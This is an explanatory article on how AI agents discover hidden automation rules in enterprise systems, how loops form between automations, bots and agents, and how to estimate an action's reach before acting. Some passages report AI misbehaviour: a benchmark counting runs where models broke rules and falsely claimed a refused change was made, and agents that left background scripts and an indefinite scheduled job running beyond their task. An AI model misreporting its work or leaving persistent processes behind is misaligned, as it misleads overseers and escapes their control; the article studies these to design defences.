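In one training task, an agent registered six pieces of equipment. The evaluator reported that one of them, entered at $10,500, had a stored cost of $12,575. It stopped at that first error and never checked the rest. The harness treated the other five, all entered at $9,000 or less, as correct, and guessed that the system adjusted costs above $10,000.

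The testing agent registered more equipment. An item entered at $9,000 came back as $10,850 and one at $10,000 as $12,000, which ruled out the threshold. The stored cost had risen by $1,150 for an extra $1,000, so the pattern was

stored cost = 1.15 × entered cost + 500

The formula held in tests at $12,000 and $20,000 and for several cheaper items. The agent also found that if it corrected the cost later, the correction stayed as entered. It then stored the rule with advice to check the cost after registering an item and correct it if necessary.

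During the test, the agent searched ServiceNow's business-rule table for a rule that adjusted costs and found none. The adjustment came from a workflow, which ServiceNow stores elsewhere. An agent that relied on reading that table alone would have concluded that nothing would adjust the cost.

### Results on 20 tasks

Gao and colleagues split the 50 tasks that Gupta and colleagues wrote into 20 for training, 10 for choosing between versions of the harness, and 20 kept for the final test. "Safe completion" means the same as success under constraint.

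| Model | Plain agent | E-LEDGER before learning any rules | E-LEDGER with WorldAbduct | Cost per task, plain and full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 35% | 35% | 65% | $1.36, $3.75 |
| Kimi-K3 | 20% | 25% | 70% | $1.70, $8.10 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35% | 30% | 75% | $0.12, $0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25% | 50% | 80% | $0.41, $0.90 |

Each of the 20 tasks is worth five points, and the researchers ran each configuration only once. Across the four models, safe completions rose from 23 to 58 out of 80, too large a difference to attribute to chance. WorldAbduct's lead over MemoHarness, the best competing way of improving the harness, was only one to three tasks per model, which could easily be chance.

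The test also favoured methods that remember rules. The researchers split the tasks by version, so every template in the final test had also appeared in training, with the same workflows behind it. The result shows an agent can reuse what it has learned about a system on similar work. It is weak evidence of how well the agent would handle a new kind of task, and no evidence of how it would do on another company's system.

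The researchers then removed parts of the system, using GLM-5.3-Flash:

| Version | Safe completion | Tasks without a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 75% | 95% |
| Without the stored hidden rules | 40% | 85% |
| Without tracking the records' current state | 65% | 90% |
| Without the policy check in code | 70% | 90% |
| Storing guesses without testing them | 65% | 85% |

The stored rules made the biggest difference, at seven tasks. The other differences are one or two tasks each, too small to rank reliably. Still, it makes sense that untested guesses led to more violations, since the equipment example began with a plausible guess that was wrong.

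The testing agents ran 64 checks across the four models. They accepted 50 guesses unchanged and eight after revision, and left six unresolved. Merging duplicates left 54 rules, which the researchers compared with the real workflows. They judged 49 fully correct and five partly correct, and found none whose basic mechanism was wrong. The partly correct rules usually had a condition that was too narrow or too broad.

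### Whether to learn, read or probe

The researchers disagree partly because their agents had different access to the system and its rules. Gupta and colleagues' agents received no rules, so it seemed promising to have agents learn how the system behaves and test their ideas with trial actions. Sethumadhavan Nair and colleagues assumed that agents could read the rules, and Gao and colleagues had a disposable copy of the system to experiment on.

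In *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems*, Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) combined the methods in an agent that reads rule definitions, edits test records to see what happens, and writes down each rule it infers. The agent then answers questions from its notes. The researchers used 600 questions about a ServiceNow system with nine tables and 25 rules to compare it with a discovery agent that read the live system afresh for each question.

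The agent with notes averaged an overlap of 81.8 per cent, against 74.0 for the one that read afresh. Both found about the same share of the real changes, but the agent with notes predicted fewer that never happened. It needed between 91 and 480 actions to build and update its notes, a cost that the researchers estimate it recovered after 45 to 86 questions. (The scores are much higher than on CascadeBench, but the rules were fewer and each had a simple, fixed effect.)

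The researchers also changed the rules during the experiment without telling the agent. All three language models they tried detected when a rule's effect changed and when a new rule appeared, but none dropped a rule that the researchers had switched off. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept such a rule in its notes even though it edited the relevant fields eight times with no effect and 35 times read a rule list that no longer included the rule. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the agent had to explain an unexpected value, while nothing in its procedure required it to explain why an expected effect was missing.

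An outdated rule can cause data errors as well as false alarms. One such rule recalculated an order line's total when its quantity or unit cost changed. An agent that still relies on it will change a quantity from 2 to 20 and leave the old total in place. If the notes record where each rule came from, an ordinary program could compare them with the current list before every task and flag any rule that is missing from it.

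| Method | What it needs | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on past changes | Thousands of recorded changes | Unfamiliar or recently edited rules |
| Reading the rules each time | Permission to view them | Rules in places the agent doesn't look, and long chains |
| Probing with trial edits | A safe copy of the system | Effects the agent doesn't think to test for |
| Keeping written notes | Reading, probing or both | Rules that an administrator has since removed |

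Reading is the best starting point for most agents because it changes nothing and shows the current rules. Written notes are worth keeping if an agent works on the same system every week, and an administrator can read and correct them, unlike a fine-tuned model's weights. Probing is most useful when an agent finds nothing by reading but the results still look wrong, as with the equipment costs.

This ranking comes only from experiments on ServiceNow. The benchmarks score changes to the platform's database, so they don't measure whether an agent can foresee what a webhook's recipient will do. Sethumadhavan Nair and colleagues also acknowledge that a discovery agent without permission to read the rules does no better than a model working from the prompt alone.

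### What probing risks outside a sandbox

To work out the cost formula, the testing agent created records for a user and 11 pieces of equipment that didn't exist. This was harmless in a sandbox, but in a company's real records the fake equipment would have added about $125,000 to the recorded value of its equipment. Gao and colleagues' checks took roughly 1,040 actions across the four models. On a live platform, any of these could have triggered an email, an approval request or a webhook to a supplier.

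Cleaning up afterwards is risky too, because deleting a test record can also trigger automations. Agents often don't clean up properly. *InfraBench* (2026) tested infrastructure agents in 18 configurations and found leftovers from deployments and missing cleanup in all of them.

A probe that finds nothing may have been too small or too short. The cost adjustment was easy to catch because it happened about a second after the item was created, but the same probe would have missed a satisfaction survey sent a day later.

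Testing an edit in a copy of the system avoids direct harm if the copy's email and outside connections are disconnected. But a disconnected copy can't show how outside recipients respond, and it becomes less accurate as administrators change the original. An agent without a copy should treat a trial edit in the live system like any other edit and find out which automations the edit might set off before making it.

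### Newer models and tests on code

The models Gupta and colleagues tested date from 2025, and newer ones handle business tasks much better. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows in areas such as retail and banking, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5 per cent of attempts, GPT-6 Astra on 58.3 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6, which is also in the CascadeBench table, on 32.1 per cent. Newer models would probably score higher on CascadeBench when they have the rules. Without the rules, even a much better model has little basis for predicting the effects, because its training data doesn't include what one company's administrators decided last month.

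Newer models can also be wrong about their own edits. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) covers 19 models and reports 290 runs in which a model broke a rule and made a false claim, most often that it had made a change the system had refused. It recommends checking the system itself after an agent reports a change.

*Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs* (2026) reports a similar experiment on code, in which GPT-5.5 predicted test failures without running the tests. When it predicted a failure, it was right 98.7 per cent of the time, but it missed about a quarter of the failures that occurred. A model's warning is therefore worth acting on, but a change may still be unsafe if the model gives none.

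Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Software World Models*, studied a problem closer to hidden effects. A change passes all the tests in its own repository but breaks other programs that depend on it, and a model has to predict which ones. The usual method follows the known dependencies and marks everything they reach. On simulated systems, this scored 0.431 on F1, a measure that combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of real failures found. A small language model trained on the results of earlier changes scored 0.571. (F1 is more generous than overlap: for a single prediction, an F1 of 0.571 is an overlap of 40 per cent.)

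Training helped here on systems the model hadn't seen, which is a reason not to dismiss the learning approach based on the CascadeBench results. Su and colleagues found that the two methods complement each other. Following dependencies worked better for links in the dependency graph, and the trained model caught some failures that came through links missing from the graph. It caught few of these failures on real software libraries, where its F1 for them was 0.142, or 0.198 when it also saw how each program used the changed code.

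Neither of these code studies tests whether a model can predict which CI workflows or deployments a push will start. Researchers could build such a test from GitHub's records. They would give a model the workflow files and a past commit, then compare its prediction with the runs that followed.

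## Loops between automations, bots and agents

An agent that traces an edit through a platform's rules one at a time may find that they lead back to the field it started with. Each edit then triggers another of the same kind.

A single automation can cause a loop. A bot that answers every new comment on a pull request will also answer its own, since each answer is a new comment. A loop between two automations is harder to spot, because each looks sensible to its owner. In an example from *Unrolling Cycle to Decide Trigger Termination*, one rule raises an employee's salary when their allowance goes up, and another raises the allowance of anyone in the accounts department whose salary goes up. After a single pay rise in accounts, the two rules keep triggering each other because nothing in either rule stops them.

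Loops can also cross company boundaries. In a Hacker News discussion, which frontpage has copied, one commenter remembers a customer who emailed a help desk and cc'd their own IT desk. Each desk acknowledged the other's acknowledgement in a new thread, forming a loop that neither company's settings fully contained. The desks created a few hundred tickets in the hour or so it took to stop them.

### Why rules without a cycle must stop

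Database researchers worked on this problem decades before AI agents existed. *Behavior of Database Production Rules* (Aiken, Widom and Hellerstein, 1992) gave methods for checking in advance whether a set of rules is certain to stop. *An Algebraic Approach to Rule Analysis in Expert Database Systems* (Baralis and Widom) defines this guarantee to mean that the rules can't activate one another forever, whatever the database contains and whatever changes someone makes.

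The basic test uses a triggering graph with only the rules as nodes. If the graph has no cycle, the rules must stop. With *n* rules, a chain of more than *n* runs would have to use some rule twice, and the path from its first use to its second would be a cycle. So without a cycle, no chain is longer than *n* runs. Since each run makes a limited number of changes, the total is limited too.

The limit may still be very high. If 20 rules form a chain, and each run of a rule makes two changes that each trigger the next rule, the last rule runs 2¹⁹ (524,288) times.

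A cycle permits a loop but doesn't prove that one will occur. In another example from *Unrolling Cycle to Decide Trigger Termination*, a rule reacts to a new row (*X*, *Y*) by adding the row (*Y*, 0), but only if *X* is 1. The graph has an arrow from the rule to itself. If someone adds (1, 1), the rule adds (1, 0) and then (0, 0). That last row doesn't meet the condition, so the rule stops.

Debray and Hickey, in *Constraint-Based Termination Analysis for Cyclic Active Database Rules*, show how little may separate a harmless cycle from an endless one. Their rule cuts every salary by 10 per cent whenever the average is above 100, and each cut triggers the rule again. From an average of 150, the cuts lead to 135, 121.5, 109.4 and 98.4, and the rule stops. If the threshold is 0 instead of 100, it never stops. The researchers also consider a version that adds a fixed bonus *B* after each cut.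 The average after *n* rounds is then

xₙ = 10*B* + 0.9ⁿ(x₀ − 10*B*)

which moves towards 10*B*. The average falls below 100 only if *B* is less than 10, so a bonus of 9 lets the rule stop and a bonus of 10 keeps it running forever. All these versions have the same triggering graph.

No method can decide for every set of rules whether the rules will stop, so researchers have looked for arrows they can safely remove from the graph. If one rule passes on only prices above 50 and the next reacts only to prices below 50, the first can't trigger the second. *Active rule termination analysis* evaluates a method that makes this check for pairs of rules and for whole cycles. An agent can do the same less formally by finding the cycles in the graph and then reading the conditions of the rules on them. Aiken and colleagues' analysis also isolates the rules responsible for a problem, so a person has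 fewer to review.

The guarantee holds only if the graph includes every rule that could form part of a loop. Each help desk in the Hacker News example could have graphed its own rules, found no cycle and still exchanged hundreds of tickets with the other.

### When a loop dies out and when it grows

Let *R* be the mean number of new triggering events that each triggering event causes. If *T* is the expected total from one event, including the event itself, then

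T = 1 + R*T*, so T = 1/(1 − *R*)

because the first event causes *R* others on average, and each of those is the start of a chain like the first. The formula holds when *R* is below 1 and stays about the same throughout the chain. At *R* = 0.5 the expected total is 2 events, at 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. Adding one more automation to a busy platform can therefore make little difference or a great deal, depending on how close *R* already was to 1.

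At *R* = 1, a loop in which every event causes exactly one more runs steadily and never ends. Above 1, the expected total after *n* rounds is

(Rⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(R − 1)

With *R* = 1.5, that is 171 events after 10 rounds and almost 10,000 after 20.

A single trial edit can easily miss a growing loop. Suppose each event has a 60 per cent chance of causing two more and a 40 per cent chance of causing none, so the average number caused, *R*, is 1.2. The probability *q* that a chain dies out is the smaller solution of *q* = 0.4 + 0.6*q*², which is two-thirds. An agent that ran only one trial would therefore probably see the chain end by itself and conclude that the edit was safe.

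When *R* is below 1, an administrator can estimate it from a log that separates people's changes from automated ones. Over a long enough period, *R* is the share of triggering events that automations caused. If people made 700 of the last 1,000 changes and automations reacting to them made 300, *R* is 0.3. But an average can hide a loop that only rare records set off. Chains may end at once on 10,000 tickets, while on one rare kind of ticket two rules keep undoing each other's changes for hours.

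Suppose two automations undo each other's change to a support ticket every 20 seconds. Each round includes one language model call, which costs 2 cents, and sends an email to 12 people. If the loop starts at 11 in the evening and someone notices at 8 the next morning, it has run for 1,620 rounds, cost 32.40 euros and sent 19,440 emails. People might mind the emails more than the bill. But if an agent's bulk edit starts the same loop on 500 tickets, the bill is 16,200 euros, and the emails would number 9.7 million if the mail server kept up.

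### The label loop in the gemini-cli repository

In January 2026, two workflows ran in a loop overnight in the public repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. Their author, who posts as bdmorgan, explained the cause in the discussion on frontpage. One workflow removed the label `status/need-triage` from issues under certain conditions. If anyone other than a maintainer removed a label, the other workflow put it back with a friendly explanation, and it made no exception for the project's own bot. Bdmorgan submitted both at 10 or 11 at night and went to bed. By morning, the affected issues had dozens, hundreds or thousands of new messages.

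The loop on issue 16728 probably ran for between 1,150 and 1,550 rounds. The issue's page showed "4609 remaining items", which appears to count every entry in its history, and each round left three or four entries (a removal, an addition and one or two comments). Some commenters took the figure to mean about 4,600 rounds.

The comments repeated the same two texts, and ordinary rules were enough to produce them. Some readers thought a language model was arguing with itself because the bot was called `gemini-cli`. The bot was a GitHub App with its own identity, which is presumably why GitHub's rule for the built-in token didn't prevent the restarts.

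Each workflow would have passed a test on its own, because the fault lay in how the two interacted. The second workflow needed to exempt other automations as well as maintainers, and bdmorgan says the team fixed this as soon as they noticed. A commenter identified the fix as pull request 16762 and gave a matching explanation, that the bot had failed an organisation membership check.

A similar conflict had occurred years earlier in the Go programming language's project. mark-rushakoff (2018), in *x/build/cmd/gopherbot*, reported that the project's bot had removed a label on request and immediately added it again, presumably because the issue's title still contained the word "documentation". A person had to ask for each removal in that case, but at gemini-cli a workflow did the removing, so the exchange continued overnight without anyone prompting it.

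Two automations can make conflicting changes without looping if neither starts on the other's change. Gemini CLI's *Automation and triage processes* describes one job that checks every 15 minutes whether a pull request's labels match those of its linked issue and removes any that don't. Another job adds a size label when someone opens the pull request or pushes to it. If this description is taken literally, the first job would remove the size label. But the size job doesn't start on label changes, so the label would stay off until the next push. Even if the jobs did loop, the 15-minute timer would limit them to 40 rounds in a ten-hour night.

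### Loops between language-model agents

The clearest measurements of a loop between agents come from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran agents on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to chat, email and a computer's command line. One owner saw two agents replying to each other and shut one down in a panic, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. This false alarm led the researchers to try to cause a real loop, using two agents called Ash and Flux.

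| Request | What happened | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ash should check for changed files until nothing changes | Ash found one changed file, waited and stopped | About 3 minutes |
| Ash should write the time of its last check to a file and monitor that file | Ash started two background scripts and reported that setup was complete | No end set |
| Ash should compare notes with Flux in a chat | Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second Flux, then worked out the error and ended the conversation | About 6 minutes |
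| Ash and Flux should each answer the other's messages with thoughts and a question | They kept talking and designed a protocol for coordinating agents | At least 9 days |

The nine-day conversation used about 60,000 tokens. At an assumed price of 10 dollars per million tokens, that is 60 cents. The cost would be higher if the figure covers only what the agents wrote, because a model usually rereads the conversation before each reply. If *n* messages contain *m* tokens each, the rereading comes to

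m*n*(n − 1)/2

If agents exchanged 200 messages of 300 tokens each and reread all the earlier messages before writing a new one, they would write 60,000 tokens and read almost 6 million. Each round of a loop between agents can therefore cost more than the last, until the software shortens the history.

The conversation is weak evidence that agents fall into loops by accident, because the researchers had told both agents to answer every message with another question. That instruction fixes *R* at 1. The chat without that instruction ended after six minutes, even though Flux was badly confused. The experiment does show that neither agent treated nine days of aimless talk as a reason to stop. Shapira and colleagues also cite Cemri and colleagues (2025), who found circular exchanges in seven multi-agent systems.

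The background processes are probably the more worrying result. When a researcher asked what would happen with ten files instead of one, Ash correctly listed the risks of wasted resources and processes that are hard to stop. But it left the existing scripts running and offered to build a more scalable version. During the nine-day conversation, Flux also set up a scheduled job to check for messages from Ash indefinitely. Stopping the chat alone wouldn't have removed that job.

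More agents make a shared channel much less stable. If *k* agents each answer a message from another agent with probability *p*, then

R = p(k − 1)

If agents answer every message they get from each other, two agents keep a loop going at a steady rate, while three double the number of new messages each round. With five agents, each has to ignore more than three-quarters of the others' messages for the conversation to die out, and an instruction to "be helpful and responsive" encourages them to reply instead.

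### Ignoring one's own events

The usual first defence is for a bot to ignore its own actions. This would have stopped the gemini-cli loop, where commenters saw the same bot account on both sides. It doesn't stop a loop between two different bots, because each still responds to the other.

Preventing loops also requires a bot to recognise its own activity. An agent may appear as `shop-agent` in a chat, as `shop-agent[bot]` in a repository and as a number in an API response. If it borrows an employee's token, its edits appear under that person's name. A check for only one of these identities misses the others. A commenter in the discussion on frontpage had this problem with an early agent that recognised its name but not the various forms of its user ID. Flux made a related error when it read its own messages as another agent's, even though the chat software had tagged them with its user ID.

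Ordinary code that checks a message's sender against every account ID the agent uses is more reliable than asking the model whether it wrote the message. This code should run where events enter the system. Another commenter describes bots in which each behaviour has its own check, until someone adds a behaviour without one, assuming that the check happens elsewhere.

Ignoring every bot would also prevent loops between different bots, but it would disable useful chains, such as when a triage bot's labels start a test run.

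### Counting the steps

A *hop counter* is a number that travels with an event and goes up each time an automation reacts to it. AWS Lambda, which runs customers' functions when events occur, uses one by default. According to AWS, Lambda reads the count from a tracing header and stops the next run once the same triggering event has invoked a function more than 16 times. It also records the stop in a metric that administrators can monitor. AWS (2026) extended the feature to all its commercial regions in August.

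The counter works only if every step passes it on. According to AWS, it updates when a function writes to another supported service using a supported version of Amazon's programming tools. If the function calls a reseller's server, and that server later sends a new request, the count will normally start again. A loop through an outside company can therefore continue indefinitely, even if every Lambda function in it has the protection turned on.

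A depth limit is also a poor way to limit the number of runs. If each run sends two messages that each start another run, and each branch has its own count, 16 levels allow 2¹⁶ − 1 runs, or 65,535. GitHub's limit of three levels for `workflow_run` chains is much tighter, but it doesn't count the steps of a loop that passes through labels or comments.

Some legitimate work looks like a loop. A function that collects a long product list may fetch one page and then send itself a message to fetch the next, and Lambda's loop detection would stop it after about 16 pages. The owner can turn detection off for that function, but then nothing stops it if the last page never arrives. It would be better to put the page number in the message and have the function stop at a maximum.

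### Comparing messages and comparing values

Checks for duplicate message IDs don't stop loops, because every round creates a new event with a new ID. A check for repeated text would have caught the gemini-cli comments by the second or third round. But it fails when a language model writes the messages, because the model may reword them each round. Software that compares characters would treat "I've restored the label" and "The label is back in place" as different messages.

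Gemini CLI has to detect loops within a single agent's session. According to the project, a change to its loop detection divides the work between two checks. The first looks for identical tool calls. The second asks a language model to judge whether the agent is stuck, and it has to exempt batch work, in which an agent makes nearly the same edit to many files. The change made the second check start at 40 turns instead of 30 and run every 10 turns by default instead of every 3. Checking later and less often reduces false alarms and spending on checks, but a real loop can waste more turns before it ends.

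It's better to detect loops between systems by comparing their actions than their messages. A short program can check whether a label has been added to and removed from issue 16728 three times in ten minutes, whatever explanations the bots post.

Another defence is to write only when the new value differs from the old one. Suppose the online shop copies prices from its product database to a marketplace, and the marketplace copies changes back. Someone sets a price to 39 in the database, and the marketplace receives 39. When the marketplace sends 39 back, the database already holds that value, so nothing is written and the loop ends after one round.

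That works only if the automations agree. If one system always writes "UK" and the other "United Kingdom", each write is a real change. Both automations are idempotent, but they will still alternate forever. If *f* and *g* are the two automations, the record can settle only at a value *x* that both leave alone:

f(x) = g(x) = *x*

At gemini-cli there was no such value, because one workflow wanted the label on and the other wanted it off. A commenter on frontpage describes a less obvious case, in which a workflow runs on every commit to the main branch, generates a file and commits it if it has changed. The file contains the time of its creation, so it changes on every run. A model that rewrites a customer summary after each edit to the record can cause the same problem, since two summaries of the same facts rarely match word for word.

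### Rate limits and spending caps

A cap on how often an automation runs is the most dependable backstop because it doesn't depend on recognising an account or a message. One commenter's team keeps a short-lived count of each automation's runs and stops the automation when the count gets too high. In the support-ticket example, a limit of 20 rounds an hour would reduce the night's 1,620 rounds to 180 and the bill to 3.60 euros. A limit that stays in force until a person resets it would end the loop after 20 rounds.

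A cap on each run can still allow a loop across runs. GitHub gives an example of a workflow in which a language model reacts to three named labels and may post at most one comment per run. The list of labels keeps it from reacting to most changes, and the comment limit keeps a loop from growing, because a run can't produce two new comments. But if another bot answered each comment by adding one of the labels again, the two could keep triggering each other indefinitely. Only a limit across runs, such as a daily limit per issue, would stop that.

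A slow loop can stay below any reasonable cap. Ash and Flux averaged about 6,700 tokens a day, less than many employees use in a morning. An expiry date on the task would have caught the loop, and so would a weekly list of processes that agents have started and not stopped.

A notice that a limit has been reached can also trigger an automation. Another commenter in the discussion on frontpage recalls setting up automatic replies between two school email accounts about 20 years ago. When the mailboxes filled up, the server sent "out of space" messages, which triggered more replies. The email server eventually failed, which also took down the school's logins. Alerts about an automation's cap should therefore go somewhere the automation doesn't read.

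These are my own estimates of how the main defences would have worked in three of the cases:

| Defence | gemini-cli labels | Ash and Flux | File with a timestamp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignoring one's own events | Stops it | No effect, with two agents | Stops it |
| Checking for identical text | Stops it | Fails, because the wording varies | Fails, because the time varies |
| Writing only when a value changes | Fails, because every write is a change | Doesn't apply | Works if the comparison leaves out the time |
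| A cap of 20 rounds a day | Stops it after 20 | May never be reached | Stops it after 20 |

An agent can also form a loop with an automation that wouldn't loop by itself. For example, Argo CD's self-healing undoes a repair made directly to the cluster within seconds. An agent told to keep the program working may then repeat the repair, mistaking each reversal for a new fault. When something reverses an agent's edit, the agent should find out which account or controller did it before trying again. If it can't, it should leave the record alone and tell the person who assigned the task.

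## Estimating the reach of an action before taking it

After an agent has read the workflow files, listed the webhooks and queried the business rules, it has several separate lists and still has to decide whether to make the edit. It can combine the lists into one triggering graph, trace each path that starts from its own action, and roughly estimate the consequences at the end of each one.

### Following the paths

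1. Name every event the action will cause. A commit may cause both a push and an update to a pull request, and a bulk edit causes an event for every record.
2. For each event, add the automations that can react to it, using the files and lists. Where the agent couldn't read a list, it adds a node labelled "unknown".
3. Evaluate each automation's condition with the actual old and new values. If the condition clearly fails, drop that edge for this action.
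4. Mark each remaining edge. It is *certain* if the automation is active and its condition holds, *conditional* if the outcome depends on a value the agent can't determine, and *unknown* if something may be listening but the agent can't find out what.
5. Treat every change that an automation makes as a new event and return to step 2. A path ends when it reaches a person, an outside company or a node the agent has already visited. In the last case the agent has found a possible loop.

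A path is never more certain than its least certain edge, and a path with two uncertain edges is less certain than either edge. For example, if an automation has a 50 per cent chance of running and, if it runs, a 40 per cent chance of triggering an email, the chance of the email is 20 per cent.

### Filling gaps from past events

Records of earlier events can supply edges that no list contains. An audit log may show that an automation's account edited the stock table after each price change. The best evidence is an identifier that travels with the work. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard, defines a header that programs attach to their requests:

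```
traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The longest number identifies the whole chain of work, and the next one identifies the request that led directly to the current request. If a price edit and a later email share a chain number, an engineer can follow the request numbers back from the email to check whether the edit led to it.

According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for messaging spans*, a sender using a message queue has to attach its trace context to each message, or nobody can link the sender's trace directly to the consumer's. A consumer that handles 50 messages at once has no single parent, so it records a link to each message.

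These identifiers often get lost. In *Backstitch* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), engineers at TikTok and Douyin found that 673 of 1,133 services lost them in at least one place. Of 1,088 calls that appeared to start without a request, about 16 per cent had lost their link to one, while 53 per cent had no request behind them or were detached on purpose. An agent therefore can't treat a missing identifier as proof that two events are unrelated. Many organisations have no traces to search. *Model Discovery for Virtual Chaos Engineering with Incomplete Tracing* (Krasnovsky, 2026) cites a survey in which 57 per cent of 1,255 respondents used traces and 87 per cent used logs.

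Without an identifier, the agent can link events only by their timing, which can mislead it. For example, a stock report that runs every five minutes regardless of edits will, by chance, start within a minute after about a fifth of them. If it did so after 9 of the last 40 price edits, the agent has no reason to add an edge, because chance alone predicts 8. If an email job that otherwise runs once a day started within a minute after 31 of the 40, the agent should add one.

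Experiments can help identify what a request triggers. Dang and colleagues replay recorded requests to an unmodified copy of a service and compare the calls that appear with those seen while the copy is idle. Calls that appear only during the replay probably result from the requests.

Even good traces produce an incomplete map. *Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models* (2025) mapped the same demonstration application repeatedly and found between 22 and 30 edges per run. An agent should combine the maps from several runs, since a rare reaction may appear in only one.

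### Undoing, timing and cancelling

For each endpoint, the agent should record whether anyone can undo the effect, how soon it happens and whether someone can cancel it first. Nobody can take back an email once it is sent, but if a job sends it at six in the evening, an employee can stop it before then.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, grade tool calls from R0, for calls that only read, to R4, which includes sending content to outsiders. They set three requirements for an exact undo:

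- a full record of the earlier state
- permission for the agent's own account to restore it
- no outsider who has already seen the change or acted on it

They also found that restoring a whole file to its earlier state can erase what a colleague has written since, so an undo that is safe at first may do damage a few hours later.

Their software gives R4 to any call it doesn't recognise, which is a sensible default. But when an edit triggers an incidental notification, the scheme grades the edit by how well someone can restore the edited record. A price edit that emails 3,000 customers could therefore get a mild grade. An agent should grade what happens at the end of each path the call sets off, as well as the call itself. The grades also depend on judgement. Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft ratings with an AI's help and agreed with only 75.

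### Adding up the expected loss

The agent can now estimate the expected loss:

E = Σ *q*ᵢ(1 − *k*ᵢ)*c*ᵢ

The sum covers all endpoints, including unknown ones. For each, *q* is the chance that the action causes an unwanted effect there, *k* is the chance that someone stops or reverses the effect in time, and *c* is the loss if nobody does. The losses can be added even when one mistake would cause several of them at once.

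The expected loss can be small even when a disastrous loss is possible. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 500,000 euros has the same expected loss as a certain loss of 500 euros. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) therefore uses two limits, one on the expected loss and one on the probability of a loss above a set size.

### A worked example: 400 lines in a price file

Suppose the online shop sells a kettle for 29 euros that should cost 39, and loses 30 euros an hour as a result. An employee asks an agent to correct the price. The agent also plans to put all 400 prices in the file into one format, so that 1299 becomes 1,299.00. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

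A push starts the website build and a program that copies prices to the product database. Both use code in a repository that the agent can't open. The agent estimates a 10 per cent chance that this code will read the comma as a decimal point and offer a 1,299-euro oven for 1.30 euros. The database notifies a partner of changed prices and, at six in the evening, emails customers whose wish-list products have become cheaper. The agent also got an access error when it asked who else subscribes to price changes.

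| Endpoint | Edge | When | Undo or cancel | *q* | *k* | *c* (euros) | Expected loss (euros) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Website build | Certain | 3 minutes | Another build, but orders may have arrived | 10% | 50% | 2,000 | 100 |
| Partner notification | Certain | Seconds | Neither | 10% | 0% | 1,500 | 150 |
| Customer email | Conditional on a lower price | 6 pm | Cancel until 6 pm | 10% | 80% | 4,000 | 80 |
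| Other subscribers | Unknown | Unknown | Assume neither | 10% | 0% | 2,000 | 200 |

The first two edges are certain: the build will run, and the partner will be notified about the kettle. Whether either causes harm depends on what the comma changes.

The agent can make the whole edit now or limit it to the kettle. It can also test the edit on a copy first, which would catch a misread comma nine times out of ten but can't reveal the other subscribers. Or it can ask a colleague who has access to the code and the list, which removes 90 per cent of the risk but costs 15 euros of the colleague's time and means waiting two hours.

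| Option | Known paths | Unknown subscribers | Delay and staff time | Total (euros) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make the whole edit now | 330 | 200 | 0 | 530 |
| Test on a copy for 20 minutes, then make the whole edit | 33 | 200 | 10 | 243 |
| Ask, then make the whole edit | 33 | 20 | 75 | 128 |
| Correct only the kettle | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The kettle's new price contains no comma, and a higher price doesn't meet the email's condition, so the known paths add nothing to the narrow option. For the unknown subscribers, the agent can use the shop's history. None of the last 60 small price edits caused a known problem. If the chance of a problem had been *p* each time, the chance of 60 clean edits would be

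(1 − *p*)⁶⁰

which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 5 per cent. In general, after *n* clean trials, 3/*n* is a reasonable upper limit for *p*. At a cost of 400 euros for an error in one product, the expected loss is at most about 20 euros. The history tells the agent little about an edit to 400 lines, so it can't use the same 5 per cent there.

The agent should correct the kettle now, which would still be the best option if its loss were six times as high. The format can wait once the kettle is fixed, and the choice is then between testing on a copy (233 euros) and asking (68 euros). *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the general rule of handing over a decision when the agent's expected loss exceeds the expert's plus the cost of asking. Here the agent should ask, or leave the format alone if a tidy file is worth less than 68 euros to the shop.

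If the agent had counted the unknown subscribers as zero, testing the format change would have appeared to cost 33 euros, and asking about it 48 euros. The agent would therefore have tested the change, found nothing wrong and pushed it to subscribers it had never identified. Counting unknown edges as zero also produces the lowest estimates for the accounts with the fewest permissions, because those accounts can read the fewest lists.

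The agent could search further for the answer before asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) shows that, for a single task, the best policy is to search until a set number of attempts have failed and then ask. In its example, the agent asks at once when the penalty for asking is 1.5 units or less, after three failed attempts when it is 8, and after six when it is 60.

### Systems that estimate risk before execution

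GuardedAct tries repairs on a simulated copy of the system before running them, and estimates their reach by multiplying each service's traffic by its chance of degradation. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* reports 500 trials on a test application with five kinds of fault. When a language model's repairs ran directly, they degraded 25.6 per cent of the services that had been healthy. GuardedAct reduced this to 5.2 per cent and raised the share of successful recoveries from 64 to 87.4 per cent. The simulation took about 8 seconds per action, and GuardedAct sent 35 per cent of actions to a person.

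It decides which actions to send by calculating

confidence = 1 − (B/Bₘₐₓ)(1 − *r*)

where B is the blast radius, Bₘₐₓ is the largest among the candidate repairs and *r* is how easily someone can reverse that type of action. Anything below 0.6 goes to a person. This formula has a flaw. Redirecting traffic has an *r* of 0.3, so if it is the riskiest candidate, its confidence is 0.3 and a person reviews it. If the model also proposes something twice as damaging, the confidence in redirecting traffic rises to 0.65 and it runs automatically, although its effects are the same. A fixed limit on B would avoid this. GuardedAct also assumes a complete dependency graph, so it has no entry for unknown edges.

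Other systems have a language model forecast an action's consequences. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses forecasts of immediate and later risks to make an agent revise its actions. On a test of computer use, compliance with safety policies rose from 87 to 99 per cent and task success from 22 to 35 per cent.

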